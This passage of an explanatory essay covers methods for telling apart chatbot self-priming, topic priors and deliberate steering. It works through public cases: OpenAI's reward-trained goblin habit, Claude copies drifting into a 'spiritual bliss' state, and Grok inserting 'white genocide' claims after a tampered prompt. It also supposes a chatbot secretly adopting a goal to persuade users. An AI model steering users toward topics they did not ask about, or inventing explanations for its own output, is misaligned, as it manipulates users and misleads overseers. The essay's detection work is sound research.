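Traces of the chatbot's first mention are hardest to remove from user messages, because a user can refer to the topic or be influenced by it without naming it. A user who has seen the chatbot bring up meditation might ask for "another one of those exercises", or ask about sleep when they would otherwise have asked about boxes. Writing all the user messages before the test prevents this, but then the user can't answer the chatbot's questions, so the conversation may become less natural.

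### What else a reset removes

A chatbot often has good reasons to return to a topic. If the user said that meditation helped and later asks what to do the night before a move, mentioning meditation again would be useful. A reset that removes the user's earlier comment also removes this reason, so fewer mentions after a reset do not mean that the missing ones were self-primed.

Resetting the context can have a large effect even without self-priming. Suppose a chatbot mentions meditation in 10% of its replies when the context includes the user's remark about stress and in 1% otherwise, regardless of its own earlier mentions. If the user brings up stress only in the first of 20 messages, the chatbot averages 2.0 mentions with the full history. With only the current message in context, it averages 0.29, because the remark about stress is missing from every later turn. A tester might attribute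 the whole drop to self-priming. Blanking only the chatbot's replies would keep the remark in context, and the average would stay at 2.0.

Resets can't separate self-priming from adaptive pursuit either. A chatbot has to see a refusal to adapt to it, so if the tester removes the conversation, re-mentions may fall whether they came from priming or from pursuit. Fresh conversations are well suited to measuring a topic prior, but they can't reveal habits that only appear late in a long chat, for example after twenty turns.

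Some resets also change how the model writes. When Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with summaries, the median length of new replies fell by about 25%. Shorter replies have less room for stray remarks, so mentions of meditation could become rarer for that reason alone. Repeating the reset with a placebo topic would help reveal this, because mentions of that topic should become rarer too.

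Even a placeholder can affect the result. In the test with blanked replies, the researchers added a system prompt that explained the placeholders and told the model to "Focus only on answering the user's most recent message." That instruction is reasonable for measuring answer quality, but in a steering test it could discourage the model from raising meditation at all. The tester should use a neutral placeholder without such an instruction, or give the same instruction in the conversations with full history.

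Deleting the conversation history removes the model's first mention of the topic, but also changes the length and subject of the context. Replacing the model's replies with neutral text of the same length controls for length, but still removes everything useful the model said about boxes, insurance and the old flat.

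## Reading the results together, with public cases

Each control rules out only some explanations, so a tester usually needs several results from the same chatbot to identify a cause. The table below assumes the tester has also run a placebo topic and replayed some of the conversations, cutting the chatbot's first mention and sending the saved user messages again.

| Pattern | Explanation it favours | What to check next |
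|---|---|---|
| First insertions are no more common than for the placebo topic, but re-mentions are common and vanish when the tester removes the first mention | Self-priming | Whether a placebo topic recurs as readily once it is in the context |
| First insertions are common in fresh chats about unrelated subjects | Topic prior | Saved memories and the system prompt |
| First insertions start or stop abruptly across many chats | A change to the system prompt | The date of the change |
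| Re-mentions become rarer when users stop taking up the topic, while first insertions stay as common | User echo | Whether a simulated user repeats the topic more than people do |
| Re-mentions continue after the tester removes the first mention | A topic prior, or something else in the conversation | The rate in fresh chats on the same subject |
| After a refusal, the model returns by a new route more often than it does with the placebo topic | Adaptive pursuit remains possible | Whether the new route answers the user's reason for refusing |

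Real results will often have more than one cause. Suppose the house-moving chatbot has a 2% hazard for meditation and about the same for origami, the placebo topic. After it first inserts meditation, it mentions it again in 30% of turns. The tester cuts the insertion and replays the conversations. If the rate drops to 2%, the first mention explains the whole excess of 28 percentage points. If the rate drops only to 12%, the first mention explains 18 points and something else explains the other 10. The most likely cause of those 10 is the subject of the conversation, because the chats in which the model raised meditation will tend to be ones that invite it.

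The last row is worded cautiously because a new route can arise without any pursuit. If a user declines meditation while discussing boxes and later asks about sleep, a stray mention of meditation will naturally be tied to sleep. The placebo topic gives an estimate of how often this happens. If meditation returns by a new route in 12 of 100 chats and origami in 10, chance could account for the difference. If the figures are 30 and 10, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the model may have a stronger prior for meditation.

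### Three explanations tested together

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) combined several of these controls. They asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to answer as therapy clients, and the models often described their training as a painful childhood and their safety tests as betrayal. The therapy role might have caused this, each answer might have supplied material for the next (self-priming), or the models might have had a standing tendency to talk this way (a topic prior). The researchers counted eleven recurring themes, such as punishment and fear of replacement, without knowing which condition each reply came from.

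In one experiment with 200 sessions, half kept the full history and half used a fresh chat for every question. First answers averaged 2.33 themes in both halves. A first answer has no history in either condition, so the averages should match whether or not history creates the pattern. Khadangi and colleagues nevertheless treat the match as evidence that it does not. The high number of themes in first answers is the evidence for a prior.

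Over whole sessions, the fresh chats scored 96.4% as high as the full-history ones on an overall index of the themes, so self-priming seems to have had little effect on average. With full history, however, the number of themes rose by 0.044 per question, while in fresh chats it fell by 0.037, presumably because the later questions invited fewer of them. By the eleventh question, the fresh chats contained only about three quarters as many themes as the full-history ones. This gap came from ChatGPT and Grok, while Gemini scored about the same either way.

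The results give some reason to expect self-priming to strengthen as a conversation goes on, at least in two of the three model families. They are weaker evidence about steering, because a question about a model's past invites an answer about its training. The therapy role also mattered, since the themes were more common in therapy sessions than in neutral interviews.

A second experiment left the transcript in place and added a message partway through. Contradicting the model's story did not make the themes rarer, but the contradiction mentioned training and punishment, which Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge may have reactivated the themes. After the models were told not to treat their earlier self-descriptions as memories, the number of themes per answer fell by 0.67, with much of the drop in Gemini. So the influence of earlier text can depend on how the model is told to treat it, even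 when that text stays in the context.

### Could removing the mention remove the goal?

The first row of the table is open to a serious objection. A chatbot doesn't retain its thoughts between turns, so if it adopts a goal partway through a conversation, the transcript may be the only record of that goal. Suppose that in turn six the model adopts the goal of persuading the user to meditate and writes its first suggestion. Deleting that suggestion might also delete the goal, and the re-mentions would then stop, just as they would under self-priming.

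Statisticians distinguish the *total effect* of a cause from its *direct effect*, the part that does not pass through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the goal and the intermediate step is the first mention. If re-mentions fall from 30% to 2% when the tester deletes the first mention, a goal has no direct effect on them, but its total effect could still be as large as 28 percentage points. The edit shows that the repetition depends on the text, but not whether the text serves as a record of a goal or just as words to copy.

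A replay also leaves out effects that pass through the user. Li and colleagues note that because they resend the user's messages unchanged, their estimates exclude how the user would have adapted to the edited replies. Such a test would therefore miss part of the influence of a chatbot that steers by getting users to talk about meditation.

The objection is weaker for a goal that training has built into the model. Deleting a reply doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a model with a lasting aim of promoting meditation should bring it up again in both the edited conversation and fresh ones. The exception would be a trained tendency to pursue a topic only once it has come up. If the service sends hidden reasoning back to the model, the tester can delete the visible mention first and the reasoning second. If the model still returns to the topic after the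 first deletion but not after the second, that would suggest that the reasoning was keeping the topic in the conversation, perhaps as a plan.

One reply to the objection is that a chatbot with a goal should favour the goal's topic, whereas a self-primed chatbot should favour whatever topic is in the context. A tester can check this by writing a suggestion about meditation into the sixth reply of some conversations and a similar one about origami into others, then counting how often each topic returns.

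Some evidence suggests that self-priming can happen with almost any topic. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, 35 of 50 conversations fell into loops within 25 turns, whether they began with a line from a novel or a scientific abstract. One conversation that started with train stations at night ended in a list of local shops to visit. The two models had no chatbot training or instructions, so it is hard to attribute the list to a goal.

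But the same boost to the odds raises the probability of a likelier topic by more. If one mention multiplied the odds of another by 20, a topic with a 2% chance per turn would rise to 29% and one with a 0.5% chance to only 9%, even if the chatbot had no goal. Matching the two topics on their starting rates helps but isn't enough, because equally common words can repeat at very different rates, as "Kennedy" and "except" did in Church's newswire data. Several placebo topics would be better than one, since the tester could see whether meditation falls outside their range.

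The test can also miss steering. A chatbot with the goal of keeping users talking might return to any topic they seemed to enjoy, and meditation and origami would then persist equally.

The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. If meditation recurs no more often than well-matched placebo topics, that is evidence against the chatbot having a goal of promoting meditation in particular. But if it recurs more often, a topic prior amplified by self-priming could still fully explain the difference.

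### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's account of the goblins, published in April 2026, draws on both ChatGPT's live traffic and the model's training. Its best-known figure, a 175% rise in the use of "goblin", is the least informative about the cause, because OpenAI did not separate first mentions from repeats, and an increase in repeats alone could produce a rise of that size. In the earlier worked example, a chatbot with a 2% hazard and no self-priming averages 0.40 mentions in 20 turns. If an update left the hazard unchanged but raised the re-mention chance from 2% to about 23%, the average would be 1.10, an increase of 175%.

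The mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. By my calculation, that made goblins about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. Self-priming may have widened the gap, but it does not explain why the rate differed by personality. The system prompt for Nerdy called for playful language, and the part OpenAI published does not mention goblins.

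The audit of the training rewards explains more. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and a reward score determines which kinds it will produce more often. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", which rules out the explanation that some problems call for these words more than others. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. We would expect about half if the words made no difference to the reward. OpenAI did not report how many datasets it audited or how large the advantage was.

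OpenAI also checked whether the habit depended on the Nerdy prompt. As training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the prompt. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. These findings are good evidence of a trained topic prior, because they trace the habit to a cause present before any conversation began.

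The company thinks the habit spread further when it reused the model's own answers as training examples. This loop resembles self-priming, but it changes the weights, so starting a new chat would not break it.

The size of the prior is missing. OpenAI could estimate it by comparing the share of conversations in which ChatGPT was the first to mention goblins without good reason to the share for a placebo creature, such as an otter.

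Researchers have since built a training set to give a model a goblin habit on purpose. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes having a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 10,000 ordinary user messages under an instruction always to include a goblin, then keeping only the answers that did. In one, a user who asks for the time in Perth is told about the ancient wisdom of the goblins. Testers could check their methods on a model trained on such answers, because it would have a known topic prior. A steering test that failed to find that prior in fresh chats would not be worth using on other models.

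### Claude talking to Claude

In 2025, Anthropic had two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic reported in the model's system card, a document about its safety testing, that the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence in 90% to 100% of the conversations. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with spiritual language, emojis or silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to settle into.

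Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 95.7 times per conversation. Most of those uses must be re-mentions. Each copy read its own earlier remarks and its partner's enthusiastic replies, so self-priming and echo could both have raised the count. Averages can also depend on a few extreme cases. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but a single transcript contained 2,725 of them, which accounts for 13.6 of the 15.

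The share of conversations that reached the topic is a better measure of a prior, and it was close to 100%. But the set-up made the topic more likely, since an AI model talking to another with no task might well ask what being an AI is like. A remark about consciousness in a chat about removal firms would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's automated safety tests came closer to this because they gave Claude a specific task or role. Claude entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of those interactions, which is the share that a constant chance of about 0.3% per turn would produce.

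When Anthropic let the copies end their conversations, they did so after about seven turns. These conversations usually covered consciousness and gratitude but didn't reach the bliss state. Consciousness therefore looks like a topic prior, while the bliss state seems to need a long transcript. But the copies chose when to stop, so their short conversations may have differed from the long ones in other ways.

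In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes an explanation that combines a prior with self-priming. He compares conversations between two copies of Claude to repeatedly asking an image generator to copy its own last picture, which exaggerates any slight bias. He suggests that Claude has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, too small to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, and that the two copies amplify it by building on each other's replies. He presents this as a theory.

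If each reply raises the odds of spiritual content by 10% over the reply before it, a 1% chance becomes 1.1% after one reply and 54% after 50. By the earlier sample-size formula, a tester would need about 167,000 replies at each rate to reliably detect the change from 1% to 1.1%. So a test of first insertions in fresh chats could miss a bias that dominates a long conversation.

In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said that Alexander's account seemed about right to him, but his colleague Kyle Fish said he would have expected deeper and deeper discussions of consciousness if the copies were only reinforcing whatever they had been discussing. Instead, the conversations they describe move from consciousness to manic joy and then to calm and near silence.

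Bowman had also written prompts to encourage conversations full of prophecies about the end of the world, like those he had seen in other people's transcripts. He got almost none, while the bliss state kept appearing. The test was informal, but it resembles planting a placebo topic, and it suggests that Claude's own tendencies help determine which topics take hold.

Ko and Geiping's June 2026 study of seven models, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, supports the idea that long conversations bring out such tendencies. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with other models. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for its subject. The remaining differences were mostly in style, such as flattery or comments on the conversation itself.

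When models debated their own copies, the replies started out similar across models but diverged, and each model tended to end in its own region. This still happened when the researchers removed the roles of supporter and opponent, and when they repeated some of the debates with different random seeds. The models had tendencies that barely showed in their first replies.

Ko and Geiping paired different models to test how much a partner matters. On average, the two models' final replies were 23.6% closer together than when each debated its own copy. The researchers also scored how far each model moved towards its partner, from 0 (ending where it does with its own copy) to 1 (ending where the partner does with its own copy). Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Echo therefore has a substantial effect, but its size depends on the model. Because the researchers removed differences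 between topics, we can't tell from the study whether any model pushes a conversation towards consciousness.

In a later experiment, reported in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave seven models the same open-ended prompt and had each talk to a copy of itself for 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. So the bliss state is not specific to Claude, and not every model reaches it by talking to a copy of itself.

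In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), prompts that introduced ideas about consciousness did not by themselves lead models to claim experiences, whereas prompts that directed the models' attention to their own processing did. This finding does not rule out priming as a cause of the 95.7 mentions, because a model can discuss consciousness at length without claiming to have it.

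The evidence fits a prior that influences the conversation's direction and a growing transcript that carries it further. The changes from one phase to the next are still unexplained. A tester could learn more by replacing the first remarks about consciousness with neutral ones and letting the copies continue. If they soon returned to the subject, that would be good evidence of a prior. If they settled on something else, the opening remarks mattered more than they seem to.

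### Grok and South Africa

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) reported that these included questions about video games, baseball and the streaming service Max's return to the name HBO. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered the question, then discussed attacks on white farmers.

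This case is much easier to interpret than the others because it can be counted by thread. Self-priming works within a context, so it can't carry a topic from a thread about HBO to a separate thread about baseball. Each unrelated thread therefore provides its own first insertion, as long as nobody had already raised South Africa in it. Later replies in the same thread are less useful because users asked Grok why it had changed the subject.

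The timing suggests that the insertions came from an instruction rather than a trained prior. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that they stopped within a few hours. A company can change a system prompt in minutes and affect every new reply, but a trained prior would normally last until the company retrained or replaced the model.

xAI gave the same explanation. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that xAI reversed the change and said that someone had bypassed its review process. The company had an interest in blaming one unauthorized edit, and VentureBeat noted that its account gave few technical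 details. But the start, the spread across threads and the sudden stop all fit a change to the prompt.

When asked, Grok also blamed its makers, saying that their instruction conflicted with its design (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). This is weaker evidence than the timing because, although a chatbot can sometimes report an instruction in its context, it can also invent a plausible explanation for what it has just written.

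The news reports don't show how often Grok inserted the topic. Journalists and users collected striking examples rather than a random sample, and Platformer reports that somebody later deleted many of the replies. To estimate the hazard, a researcher would need all the replies from those hours, including the ones that answered the question without bringing up the topic.

Two months later, xAI published a more detailed investigation of another failure, "undesired responses" from Grok on 8 July (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and traced the behaviour to particular lines in the instructions. One was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. This doesn't name a topic, but it could make Grok more likely to pick up whatever was already in the thread. A tester who suspects a system prompt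 should therefore also check lines that don't mention the topic and, where possible, repeat the test with different lines removed.
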